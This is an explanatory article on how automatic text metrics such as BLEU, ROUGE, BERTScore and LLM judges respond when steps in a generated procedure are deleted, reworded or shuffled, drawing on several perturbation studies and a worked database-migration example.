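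The benchmark contains 85 pairs of papers and expert briefs, but this test used only one generated brief. It shows that BERTScore can rise when half of a text is removed, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires many more texts, as in the truncation tests that other researchers ran in 2022 or the step deletions by Kanda and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues also tested a paraphrase, again on one example. They reworded the five policy implications from the experts' brief, changing the grammar and phrasing of each. Between the two versions, ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.4058, ROUGE-2 (which counts 2-grams) was 0.1606 and ROUGE-L was 0.2319. The rewording lost more than half of the ROUGE-1 score even though the meaning stayed almost the same, apart from "economic risks" becoming "economic fundamentals". But they ran the deletions only with BERTScore and the paraphrase only with ROUGE, so we don't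 know how either metric would have scored on the other test.

### Steps past the input limit

BERTScore can also fail to detect a missing step late in a long procedure, because the models it uses have an input limit. With BERT or RoBERTa, the software cuts off anything after the first 510 tokens, according to its PyPI page. English usually needs about 1.3 tokens per word, so the limit is about 400 words.

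Suppose the reference is 800 tokens long and the candidate copies the first 600, then stops. The BERTScore software compares only the first 510 tokens of each. These are identical, so the score is exactly 1, whatever the missing steps were. A repair guide often ends with the steps that make the repair safe to use, such as tightening the fittings and testing for leaks, and in this case the comparison leaves them out entirely.

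The limit may also have affected the policy brief. In the format Wu and colleagues describe, the findings take about 150 words, the methods about 100, and the policy implications another 100 to 150. The title and policy problem bring the total to around 450 words. With the default model, part of the experts' policy implications would fall outside the comparison. Deleting that section from the candidate could then reduce recall only slightly, because part of the text it was supposed to match would also be missing.

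BERTScore's PyPI page recommends XLNet, a model that accepts much longer inputs, for texts above the limit. Other models have their own limits, so without knowing which model was used and how long the texts are, a reader can't tell whether a BERTScore of 0.95 covers a whole procedure or only its first two pages.

### One vector for the whole text

The other kind of embedding metric takes the cosine between the embeddings, or vectors, of two whole texts. This score can't be traced through word matches, but a simplified model shows why one missing step changes it so little.

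Suppose the vector of a text is the sum of the vectors of its steps. Give every step's vector length 1, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between any two of them. If the reference has $n$ steps and the candidate keeps $m$ of them, the cosine between the two texts is

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{m\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}{n\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}}.$$

If the steps had nothing in common, $\rho$ would be 0, and losing one step of five would give a similarity of 0.894. But steps in one procedure share a topic, so their vectors point partly the same way. With $\rho$ at 0.5, losing one step of five gives 0.980, and losing one of ten gives 0.995. The shared direction, which is roughly the topic, adds up over all the steps and dilutes what is particular to each one.

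Adding up sentences like this only approximates what real embedding models do, but the approximation is fairly close. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) modeled the vectors of whole documents as weighted sums of their sentence vectors. On average, the sums accounted for 87.6% of the variance.

They also tested deletions directly, using 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. They removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the sentences and compared the vectors before and after. When they removed half the sentences from the middle of a text, the median cosine was still 0.95. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the simplified formula gives 0.957 for a ten-sentence text that loses half its sentences. The agreement is partly luck, since 0.5 was chosen for convenience, but it suggests that such a high score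 doesn't require any unusual behavior in the model.

Removing half the sentences from the beginning of a text gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing them from the end. Whichever sentence came first also received more weight when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the cause isn't just that writers put important things first. Lee and colleagues suspect that this happens because training typically cuts off the ends of long texts, so models are trained on more beginnings than endings. Leaving out the first step of a procedure therefore tends to lower the cosine more than leaving out a later one. In the database example, omitting the instruction to stop the server would probably lower it more than omitting the instruction to back up the data.

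They used ordinary prose and truncated texts that exceeded a model's input limit. Deleting anything beyond that limit would have had no effect, so deletions at the end may look more harmless than they were.

A change of only a few words can be decisive. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a model that produces sentence embeddings. The original is a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant program. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. This is one sentence, chosen to illustrate a known problem, but "do not" is also a very small part of most instructions.

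### Fluent text with most of its content gone

The candidates so far have kept some of the reference's content, but in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) studied texts that had lost nearly all of it. They wanted to store text in less space by deleting parts of it and having a language model fill in the gaps later. To test this, they compared rebuilt BBC news passages with the originals, using BERTScore, ROUGE-L and the share of the original's named people, places and organizations that reappeared.

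Zou and colleagues' crudest method deleted characters at regular intervals. Once less than half the characters were left, the model rebuilding the text could no longer identify the subject and wrote a different news story of about the same length. BERTScore leveled off near 0.86, while ROUGE-L fell to 0.09. When a tenth of the characters remained, only 1.4% of the original names reappeared. In the rebuilt text, 93% of the names didn't occur in the original. Zou and colleagues conclude that prose in the same genre scores above 0.8 whatever it asserts.

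Even the low end of the narrow score range is high, because texts of the same kind, such as two news stories or two sets of repair instructions, share a lot of vocabulary and phrasing. Language models usually produce fluent text of the right kind, so almost any procedure they write will get a high raw score, even if steps are missing.

A fixed floor would be harmless if the ranking above it were right, and it often was. Zou and colleagues deleted whole words according to how common they are. Keeping 90% of the text preserved 94% of the names and gave a BERTScore of 0.984, while keeping 10% preserved 27% of the names and gave 0.853. The score fell at every stage in between, so it does reflect large losses.

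BERTScore was worse for choosing between methods. One method decided what to delete by estimating which kinds of words would lower BERTScore least if removed. With half the text kept, it scored 0.948, compared with 0.931 for the method based on word frequency, but it recovered only 65% of the names, compared with 72%. ROUGE-L also gave the worse method a higher score, so this mistake wasn't specific to embeddings.

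*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similar result from training a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal representation of it. Training on examples picked for their high BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and the details. Training on examples an LLM judge picked for gist or for detail improved both, even though BERTScore fell. The scores were rescaled, so BERTScore's narrow raw range doesn't explain these results.

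### Built to tolerate rewording

Zhang and colleagues, among others, designed embedding metrics to give credit for similar words, and there is a good reason to do so. Models often reword things, and a metric that treats "shut down" and "stop" as unrelated will reject many procedures that work. There is also strong evidence that BERTScore generally ranks translation systems better than BLEU does, which is the kind of job it was built for. Across 16 German-to-English systems, its correlation with human ratings was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. BLEU did better on five Turkish-to-English systems, with 0.657 against 0.499.

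BERTScore should also help with the database example, where MISSING scores 0.913 on ROUGE-1 and REWORDED scores 0.679. If the words REWORDED shares with the reference match perfectly, and its other words, such as "apply" for "run", match with an average similarity of 0.95, its BERTScore F1 would be about 0.984, almost level with 0.988 for MISSING.

But almost closing the gap leaves the two candidates practically tied, even though one works and the other loses the data. Which one scores higher depends on small differences in similarity. If the substitutes for the missing backup step average 0.85, REWORDED wins only if its reworded parts average more than about 0.96. If the substitutes average 0.95, the reworded parts need nearly 0.99. Because BERTScore gives partial credit for the missing backup in the same way that it gives credit for "shut down", it can separate the two candidates only if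 real synonyms match much better than words that merely belong to the same topic.

The claim that whole-text vectors tolerate rewording is doubtful. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested a small embedding model on 8,327 short texts, each with two variants. One variant copied the text but changed a single fact, such as the metal in a set of physics calculations. The other kept all the facts but reworded everything. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.9919 for the faulty copies and 0.8269 for the correct rewrites. The faulty copy was closer to the original in 99.58% of cases.

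This is a harsh test because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But length explains only part of the result, since the faulty copies still scored 0.12 higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown the least. The faulty copies had a changed fact rather than a missing step, but both errors leave a near-copy of the original that is wrong in one place.

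Adeola then retrained the model to rank the correct rewrites first. It did so in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but the faulty copy still ranked first in most cases. The retrained model also seemed to penalize omissions more. It became worse at judging summaries, which leave things out by design, and its correlation with expert ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Penalizing omissions would help when scoring procedures, but a vector that changes with every omission still wouldn't show whether the missing text was a backup step or a pleasantry.

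## What happened to the scores when researchers removed steps on purpose?

A perturbation test starts with a good text, damages it in a known way and compares the scores before and after. The researchers do the damage themselves, so they know how much is missing without asking anyone to grade the result. Removing the policy brief's sections one by one was a perturbation test on a single text. Other researchers have run such tests on hundreds or thousands.

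### Summaries cut short

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran tests like this on a dozen metrics. For summaries and translations, they used texts that already existed in at least two human versions, with one version as the candidate and the rest as references. They scored the intact candidates, damaged them and scored them again. To pass, a metric had to give the damaged texts a lower average score than the intact ones, and the average had to keep falling as the damage grew. For example, texts with 20% cut off had to score lower on average than texts with 10% cut off.

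This rule is lenient. A metric passes if its average score drops even slightly, so it can pass while its score rises for many individual texts.

In one test, truncation, He and colleagues cut words off the end of published summaries, usually three sentences long, of 100 news articles. The references were ten summaries of each article by other people. BERTScore precision, BERTScore F1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all failed. So did most variants of BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns it, and the overall score from UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality. BERTScore recall passed. BLEU passed every test, but He and colleagues ran it only on translations.

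BERTScore failed on the summaries because its precision rose as they got shorter, which canceled the fall in recall. Higher precision also raised the score of the shortened policy brief. He et al. suspect that different people's summaries of an article are more alike at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words that matched worst.

A similar calculation shows how ROUGE-L could fail. As the section on word overlap showed, removing a stretch of text raises F1 when the share of its words that match is less than half of F1. The intact summaries had an average ROUGE-L of 0.286, so the threshold here is about one matching word in seven. A closing sentence can easily fall below that if the other summarizers left out its content or phrased it differently.

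On 1,000 German-to-English translations, mostly single sentences, every metric passed the truncation test. The two human translations of each sentence usually differed by only a few words, which He and colleagues think made the truncation easier to detect. For other texts, they recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 separately, or giving recall more weight in F1.

The researchers removed words rather than steps, and a summary that breaks off mid-sentence isn't much like a procedure that is missing its backup step. But the contrast between summaries and translations still matters for any test on procedures, because a test that creates its outputs by deleting steps from the reference is scoring near-copies, and metrics detect omissions most easily in those.

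### Nearly 5,000 workflows with steps removed

Kanda and colleagues used 4,973 workflows of at least five steps from the benchmark by Qiao and colleagues as references. They had GPT-4o produce nine altered versions of each, 44,757 in total. It deleted steps in three versions, merged steps in three ("locate the mug in the kitchen and pick it up"), and reworded steps in three without changing their meaning. For each kind of change, it altered 10% of the steps in one version, 30% in another and 50% in the third.

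These percentages are approximate for most of the workflows because Kanda and colleagues rounded up the number of steps to remove. The median workflow has six steps, so "10%" usually means removing one step, "30%" two and "50%" three. A five-step workflow also loses three steps at the 50% level.

The table gives the average scores at the three levels, in order. An unaltered workflow would score 1 on BLEU, BERTScore and Graph F1, and the top score from the LLM judge, GPT-4o, is also 1. Graph F1 is a structural metric that matches steps one to one and then compares how they are linked.

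| Metric | Steps deleted | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| LLM judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

BLEU is sensitive to missing steps. Its score fell from 0.79 to 0.29 as the deletions grew, the steepest fall of any metric in the study. Someone who only wants to know whether a near-copy has lost a lot of text could use it.

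BLEU also falls when a workflow is complete but reworded. A workflow that lacks one step scores 0.79 on average, while a complete workflow with two of its six steps reworded scores 0.66. A workflow that lacks two steps scores slightly higher (0.52) than a complete one with three steps reworded (0.50). An engineer who used BLEU to choose between two new versions of a workflow would often pick the incomplete one.

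Graph F1 has the same problem to a lesser degree. A missing step leaves it at 0.90, but rewording half the steps lowers it to 0.85. It matches steps by the similarity of their embeddings, so a step that GPT-4o has reworded heavily may go unmatched and count as missing. Of the four metrics in the table, only the judge gave every group of reworded workflows a higher average than every group with deletions.

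### BLEU mostly measured length

To estimate how much of BLEU's fall comes from the brevity penalty alone, we can assume that all steps are equally long, apply the rounding rule, and average the penalty over workflow sizes of five, six and seven steps. About 77% of the workflows are one of these sizes.

| Level of deletion | Brevity penalty alone | Measured BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
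| 30% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The match is closer than would be expected from such a rough calculation, but it indicates that BLEU fell because the workflows got shorter, with changes in n-gram matches accounting for little of the drop.

This matters because a model that regenerates a workflow rarely deletes a step and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If it omits the backup but describes the migration in more detail, the brevity penalty can disappear, as it did when a useless step was added to MISSING.

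*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical notes. It tests ways of checking notes that AI systems write from doctors' conversations with patients. Random deletion lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081, but small errors planted on purpose, such as a patient's complaint inserted among the physical examination findings, barely lowered it. Such an insertion adds about 17 tokens to a note of 300 to 700 words. ROUGE-1 responded to how much text had changed, so a serious but short error may barely lower the score.

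### Why BERTScore rose

BERTScore fell from 0.81 to 0.68 and then rose to 0.72 when more steps were missing. The rise comes from how Kanda and colleagues applied the metric, so it doesn't show that BERTScore can't detect omissions.

Kanda and colleagues compared the first step of one list with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on, then averaged the results. They did this instead of pairing each word with its best match anywhere in the other text. When one list was longer, they cut it to the length of the shorter one, so a six-step reference yields five comparisons after one deletion, four after two and three after three.

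Under this rule, the score depends on where a step is missing. Suppose the database procedure lacks its last step, "start the web server". The four remaining steps are identical to the first four steps of the reference, so the score is exactly 1. MISSING lacks the second step instead. "Stop the web server" still matches, but the migration is compared with the backup, the check with the migration, and the restart with the check. Three of the four pairs don't match, so the score is low. BERTScore applied in this way would probably flag MISSING, but only because the later steps have moved up one place.

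This could also explain an odd result in the table. At the mildest level, workflows with merged steps scored 0.41, about half as much as workflows missing a step, even though merging keeps every action. GPT-4o's instructions included one worked example of each kind of change. The deletion example dropped the last of seven steps, while the merging example combined the first two steps of another task, which shifts every step after them. If GPT-4o tended to imitate these examples, its deletions would have left most pairs aligned and its merges would have misaligned most of them.

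The Graph F1 scores also suggest that most deletions came from the ends. Cutting a step from the middle lowers Graph F1 further because it links two steps that aren't linked in the reference. If the remaining steps always formed one unbroken piece of the reference, workflows of five to seven steps would average 0.91, 0.76 and 0.61. The measured averages were 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61.

When GPT-4o had to remove half the steps, it may have cut off the second half more often, leaving a first half that matched perfectly. That would explain the final rise without any special property of BERTScore.

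Kanda and colleagues cut the lists to equal length so that BERTScore would measure only whether the remaining steps kept their meaning, since the structural metrics already count missing steps. That is sensible when the metrics are used together, but it means the scores of 0.68 and 0.72 can't show how BERTScore responds to missing steps when it is applied to whole texts. The summaries that He and colleagues truncated are better evidence of that, because BERTScore used its own matching on them.

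### What does a score of 0.84 mean?

The engineer in the first section sees a workflow's score drop from 0.90 to 0.84 and has to decide whether the workflow still works. A well-calibrated score would help because drops of the same size would always indicate about the same amount of damage.

A BLEU score of 0.84 is ordinary for a workflow with the mildest rewording, merging or deletion. The average scores for these are 0.85, 0.87 and 0.79, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.14. A Graph F1 score of 0.84 is close to the average both for a workflow with one merge (0.86) and for a complete workflow with half its steps reworded (0.85).

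The judge separates harmless rewording from deletion much better, but it has its own calibration problem. Its average score falls from 0.64 to 0.36 between the first and second levels of deletion, but only to 0.32 at the third. A low score can therefore show that something is missing, but not whether two steps are gone or three.

Kanda and colleagues used their averages to set up alarms that go off when a metric falls below a threshold, signaling that someone should review the new workflow before it is used. They recommend a different alarm for each kind of change and report how often each one went off for individual workflows. Chain F1 is related to Graph F1 but checks only the order of the matched steps. GLEU is related to BLEU but also takes recall into account. Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the steps agrees with the reference and, as used here, also falls when steps are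 missing.

| Change to the workflow | Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 (for deletions) | BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 (for rewording) | Kendall's tau below 0.65 (for merging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps deleted | 2.9% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 58.4% | 92.2% | 70.5% |
| 50% of steps deleted | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% of steps merged | 15.0% | 6.5% | 21.0% |
| 30% of steps merged | 77.9% | 40.5% | 89.7% |
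| 50% of steps merged | 99.9% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 10% of steps reworded | 1.6% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 30% of steps reworded | 9.8% | 58.8% | 1.4% |
| 50% of steps reworded | 21.5% | 91.8% | 1.7% |

The deletion alarm missed 41.6% of the workflows that had lost "30%" of their steps. It also flagged 21.5% of complete workflows with half their steps reworded. Kanda and colleagues explain that they set the threshold at about the average score for the 30% level, and a threshold at the average catches only about half of the cases.

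Many of the misses follow from how F1 is calculated. If a workflow of $r$ steps keeps $c$ of them in one piece, its F1 is $2c/(c+r)$. A six-step workflow that loses its last two steps scores 0.80, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.75, however important those steps were. A five-step workflow that loses its last two scores exactly 0.75. A seven-step workflow loses three steps at this level, and if they are the last three, it scores 0.73 and sets off the alarm. The length of the workflow can therefore determine whether the alarm goes off, even when the loss is equally serious.

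The number of false alarms also depends on how common broken workflows are. Suppose that out of 100 regenerated workflows, 90 are complete but heavily reworded, and ten have lost about a third of their steps. At the measured rates, about 19 of the complete workflows and six of the broken ones would set off the alarm. About three out of four alarms would be false, and four broken workflows would go undetected.

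Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.85, the alarm would catch the six-step workflow with two missing steps. But complete workflows with half their steps reworded average 0.85, so many more of those would set it off too.

An alarm based on BLEU would catch 92.2% of the deletions at the 30% level, but it goes off almost as often for complete workflows when half the steps are reworded. Kanda and colleagues therefore don't recommend BLEU for detecting deletions, even though it is the most sensitive metric they tested.

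The paper's table suggests that Kendall's tau would detect deletions better than the metric the researchers chose. It caught 70.5% of deletions at the 30% level, compared with 58.4%, and flagged at most 1.7% of reworded workflows. However, it also flagged 89.7% of workflows with merged steps at the 30% level, compared with 77.9% for Graph or Chain F1. Either metric would therefore flag many workflows from a model that often combines steps, even though someone following them may still carry out every action.

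Kanda and colleagues call their thresholds a starting point and advise teams to repeat the test on their own workflows. Raising an alarm only when two metrics both cross their thresholds would reduce false alarms, but it would miss at least as many deletions as either metric alone.

### One missing step of any kind

The deletion check flagged only 2.9% of workflows at the 10% level. Kanda and colleagues intended workflows with up to about 10% damage to pass. But in a workflow of ten steps or fewer, a 10% deletion removes one whole step, which could be the backup.

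The levels depend only on how many steps were removed. GPT-4o was told to remove a certain number of steps, but not which ones. The mildest level's averages of 0.79 and 0.90 therefore cover both workflows that no longer reach their goal and workflows that have lost only a formality. Only the judge's instructions mentioned importance. Under them, a workflow missing one minor step gets a 4 out of 5, and one missing several key steps gets a 2.

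Kanda and colleagues also didn't run any of the workflows, because no shared test environment could handle tasks from so many fields. So we know how far each score fell, but not how many of the altered workflows would still have worked. Even a metric that tracked the number of missing steps perfectly might not identify which missing steps matter.

The researchers manually reviewed 90 of the altered workflows and found one that didn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o was supposed to merge steps in a procedure for sending a package by UPS. The result included printing the shipping label but left out handing over the package. It had passed the automatic checks, so a program that verifies the number of steps can miss the loss of the step that achieves the goal.

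Long workflows remain largely untested because only 22 of the 4,973 workflows have 16 or more steps, although a missing step should be hardest to notice in these. If most deletions did come from the ends, the averages are also weaker evidence about steps missing from the middle, such as the backup.

### Deletions from texts that weren't copies

Every altered workflow began as an exact copy of its reference. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead started with peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They deleted every other sentence and compared each text with a reference that someone else had written about the same thing.

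They report the change in standard deviations, so that metrics with different scales are comparable. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores before the deletion, and $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the same quantities afterward, then

$$d = \frac{\mu_M - \mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma^2)/2}}.$$

A value of −1 means the average fell by as much as scores typically differ from their mean. These results are for one collection of reviews from peer grading in classes.

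| Metric | Change after deleting every other sentence |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.04 ± 0.08 |
| BLEU | −0.19 ± 0.11 |
| BERTScore | +0.05 ± 0.19 |
| Four LLM judges | −0.39 to −0.59 |

Removing half the sentences changed neither ROUGE-L nor BERTScore by more than the margin of error, and it lowered BLEU by only a fifth of a standard deviation. In the workflow test, removing about half the steps lowered BLEU from 1 to 0.29, a drop of more than five standard deviations of the scores at that level. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different kinds of text, but a smaller drop is expected from how word overlap is calculated when texts share few words with their reference.

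This collection is limited evidence because, even before the deletions, all three metrics correlated negatively with the human ratings of the reviews, from −0.13 for BERTScore to −0.33 for BLEU. They tended to give better reviews lower scores, so it isn't surprising that they failed to detect the loss of half the text. The judges' scores correlated with the ratings at between 0.46 and 0.54, and they fell significantly after the deletions in all seven collections that Xu and colleagues tested.

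A regenerated workflow probably falls between these two cases. It describes the same task as the approved version and reuses many of its terms, but a different model or prompt will have reworded much of it. The more the wording changes, the less BLEU's fall in the workflow test applies and the more the workflow resembles the peer reviews, where removing half the text had little effect on the score.

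## Why can the steps be shuffled with little effect on the score?

Leaving out a step can lower the score because the step's words are missing too. When a model writes all the right steps in the wrong order, no words are missing, so the score can fall only if the metric accounts for position, which most metrics do only slightly.

### One backup in three places

SWAPPED contains all 25 words of the reference but runs the migration before the backup, so nobody can restore the old data. ROUGE-1 ignores order, so SWAPPED scores 1.0 on it. SWAPPED also scores 0.84 on ROUGE-L and 0.848 on BLEU. REWORDED, the paraphrase that works, scores lower on all three metrics, with 0.679 on ROUGE-1, 0.607 on ROUGE-L and 0.288 on BLEU.

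ROUGE-L's longest common subsequence can include the backup step or the migration step, but not both, because they have swapped places. It includes the migration step, which is longer, and omits the four words of the backup step, so 21 of the 25 words still match.

Moving a whole step leaves the n-grams inside it intact, so reordering steps can lower BLEU only through the n-grams that cross a boundary between steps. Swapping two neighboring steps in the middle changes three boundaries: the one before them, the one between them and the one after. One 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams cross each boundary, so up to three 2-grams, six 3-grams and nine 4-grams can stop matching. In SWAPPED, only two 2-grams, four 3-grams and seven 4-grams do. The number is lower because the backup and the migration both end in "the database", which means "the database check" still matches. The precisions for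 1-grams through 4-grams are 25/25, 22/24, 19/23 and 15/22, and there is no brevity penalty because the length is the same.

The table compares SWAPPED with two other places where a model might put the backup.

| Position of the backup | What happens | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before stopping the server | works if nobody writes to the database before the server stops | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.861 |
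| after the migration (SWAPPED) | nobody can restore the old data | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.848 |
| at the very end | nobody can restore the old data | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.932 |

ROUGE-L deducts the same four words however far the backup moves and whether or not the move does harm. BLEU gives its highest score to the version that puts the backup last. In that version, "start the web server" comes right before "back up the database". This reproduces the phrase "the web server back up the database" from the start of the reference, so only one boundary between steps fails to match.

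The ROUGE-L score also depends on a software setting. The documentation for Google Research's *rouge-score 0.1.2*, a widely used ROUGE program, lists two versions of the metric, rougeL and rougeLsum. rougeL ignores line breaks and gives SWAPPED 0.84. rougeLsum, meant for summaries of several sentences, treats each line as a sentence, so SWAPPED gets a perfect 1.0 if each step is on its own line. Hugging Face distributes a ROUGE program built on the same code, with the same two options. Some papers report rougeLsum as "ROUGE-L", so a reader may not be able to tell whether step order affected the score.

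### Longer steps make BLEU less sensitive

The number of n-grams that cross a boundary doesn't depend on how long the steps are. Suppose a reordered copy of the reference has $N$ words and $j$ boundaries that no longer match. If every step has at least three words and no n-gram matches by luck, then

$$P_n = 1 - \frac{j\,(n-1)}{N-n+1}.$$

Longer steps increase $N$ but leave $j$ unchanged, so the loss shrinks. These are the BLEU scores for a procedure of ten equally long steps.

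| Words per step | Two middle neighbors swapped | All ten steps in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.855 |
| 20 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| 50 | 0.991 | 0.973 |

A manual with 50-word steps would score 0.973 on BLEU with its steps in reverse order. ROUGE-L would give it about 0.10, because no two steps are still in the right order. Words that the steps share would raise this score somewhat. ROUGE-L is therefore much better at detecting a thorough shuffle, but it still gives 0.90 when two neighboring steps are swapped, regardless of step length. A single swap was enough to lose the data in SWAPPED.

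### Rewording removes what sensitivity there is

These calculations assume that the candidate copies the reference's wording. When it doesn't, BLEU may not respond to order at all. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain why with a simple count. Mark every place in a candidate where two neighboring words don't form a 2-gram from the reference. The pieces between those marks can go in any order without lowering the BLEU score, because no matching n-gram runs across a mark. A candidate with $k$ words and $b$ matching 2-grams has $k-b$ such pieces, so at least

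$$(k-b)!$$

arrangements score as well as the original. One 18-word translation in their paper has ten matching 2-grams, which allows 8! = 40,320 arrangements. For some translations in the same evaluation, the number was above $10^{73}$.

In REWORDED, none of the 2-grams that span the four boundaries between steps match the reference, so its five steps can be put in any of their 120 orders without lowering its BLEU of 0.288. Putting the migration before the backup, for example, would leave BLEU unchanged and ROUGE-1 at 0.679. Only ROUGE-L would drop, from 0.607 to 0.536.

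Callison-Burch and colleagues add that this freedom shrinks as a candidate approaches the reference. An exact copy has only one piece. BLEU is therefore most sensitive to order in near-copies, because reordering them can break matches across boundaries that a reworded text never had.

### Why BERTScore barely changes

Every word in SWAPPED has an identical match in the reference, so its BERTScore can drop only because context changes the words' embeddings. But when a whole step moves, each word keeps most of the words around it, so its embedding probably changes little.

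Zhang and colleagues present tolerance for changes in word order as an advantage of BERTScore. In one of their German-to-English examples, the translation reverses the order of "30,000" and "jobs" and has "will reduce" where the reference has "to cut", but the meaning is the same. BERTScore ranked the pair about where human judges did, while BLEU ranked it much lower.

Low sensitivity to order is useful when scoring lists whose order doesn't matter. *KPEval* (2023), a study of methods for scoring keyphrases, shuffled the phrases before applying BERTScore and found that the metric's agreement with human ratings hardly changed. In a procedure, however, the reader needs the steps in the right order.

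Tests that scramble individual words may not show whether a metric can detect shuffled steps. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) scrambled the words in image captions to different degrees, and BLEU-1, which counts only single words, did not distinguish between the degrees. The paper suggests that BERTScore would penalize scrambled captions because it favors grammatical text. But shuffling the steps of a procedure leaves every sentence grammatical, so a metric that penalizes scrambled words could still fail to penalize a procedure that puts the backup after the migration.

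### Shuffled sewing instructions

The most direct test of this is *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), which used 22 patterns for shirts, dresses, pants, skirts and jumpsuits from a fabric seller's website. The researchers gave GPT-4o a picture and a description of the pieces in each pattern and asked for step-by-step instructions. They wrote a reference for each pattern by hand, in the same style as the model's output.

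The paper's own metric, the tree score, ignores wording and compares the order of assembly. Each piece of fabric is a leaf of a tree, and each sewing step joins two pieces into a larger one, until the whole garment forms the root. For one skirt, the first step sews piece A to piece B, the second closes their other side seam, and the third adds the waistband, C. A language model extracts the pieces named in each step, and a set of rules builds the tree. The score is an F1 over the joins that match exactly, so missing and misplaced joins both lower it.

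Geiger and colleagues then shuffled the steps at random in one set of 22 generated instructions and scored them again.

| Metric | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.127 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| BERTScore | 0.881 | 0.878 | −0.003 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.377 | 0.322 | −0.055 |
| Tree score | 0.512 | 0.272 | −0.240 |

BLEU and BERTScore hardly moved. ROUGE-L lost 15% of its value and the tree score lost 47%.

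This is evidence that the metrics are insensitive to step order, but not that they give broken instructions high scores. A BLEU of 0.127 is low, and BLEU was already low before the shuffle. The count by Callison-Burch and colleagues may explain why it barely changed: when few n-grams match, few of the matches cross a boundary between steps, so shuffling removes very few of them. BERTScore's 0.881 looks high, but if it is a raw score from the default English model, rescaling lowers it to about 0.30 and the shuffled score to 0.28. The original instructions weren't good either, since their tree score was only 0.512.

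The fall in the tree score may exaggerate the effect of shuffling. The name of each partly assembled piece depends on everything sewn into it so far, so an early mistake can make later joins fail to match even when they are correct, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. A shuffle creates many early mistakes, and the tree score may count some of them several times.

They also tested real errors by producing 176 sets of instructions with eight prompting methods and counting four kinds of mistakes by hand: wrong joins, missing joins, joins in the wrong order, and conflicting or misused terms. A good metric's score should fall as errors per step rise, so the two should have a strong negative correlation.

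| Metric | Correlation with error rate | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.111 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.179 | below 0.05 |
| BERTScore | −0.080 | 0.29 |
| Tree score | −0.599 | below 0.001 |

Based on the squared correlations, the tree score accounts for about 36% of the variation in error rates, ROUGE-L for 3%, and the other two metrics for 1% or less. The error rates combine four kinds of error, so the result doesn't isolate order. The 176 texts also cover only 22 garments, so they aren't fully independent and the $p$-values are probably too low, but the gap between the tree score and the other metrics is still large.

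Human ratings give the tree score weaker support. Twenty people with sewing experience each read four sets of instructions and rated them on seven questions. Their ratings of whether each step made sense after the previous one had a correlation of 0.23 with the tree score, compared with −0.18 for BLEU, −0.10 for BERTScore and −0.02 for ROUGE-L. Their ratings of whether someone could assemble the garment at all had a correlation of only 0.05 with the tree score. BLEU correlated negatively with the ratings on all seven questions. The raters only read the instructions, and an order that seems plausible to a reader can still fail during sewing, so it's hard to know whether to trust the ratings or the tree score more.

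### Kendall's tau

A more general way to measure order is to match the steps first and then compare their positions. The usual formula for this is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of steps, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that are in the same order in both texts and $D$ the number in opposite orders. For $n$ steps,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for a complete reversal. $D$ is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors needed to turn one order into the other. One of the ten pairs of steps in SWAPPED is reversed, so its tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Moving the backup to the end reverses three pairs and gives 0.4. Making the backup before stopping the server gives 0.8, the same as SWAPPED, although that order may do no harm. As with BLEU, a single error has less effect in a longer procedure. Swapping two neighbors in a procedure of 20 steps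 gives 0.989.

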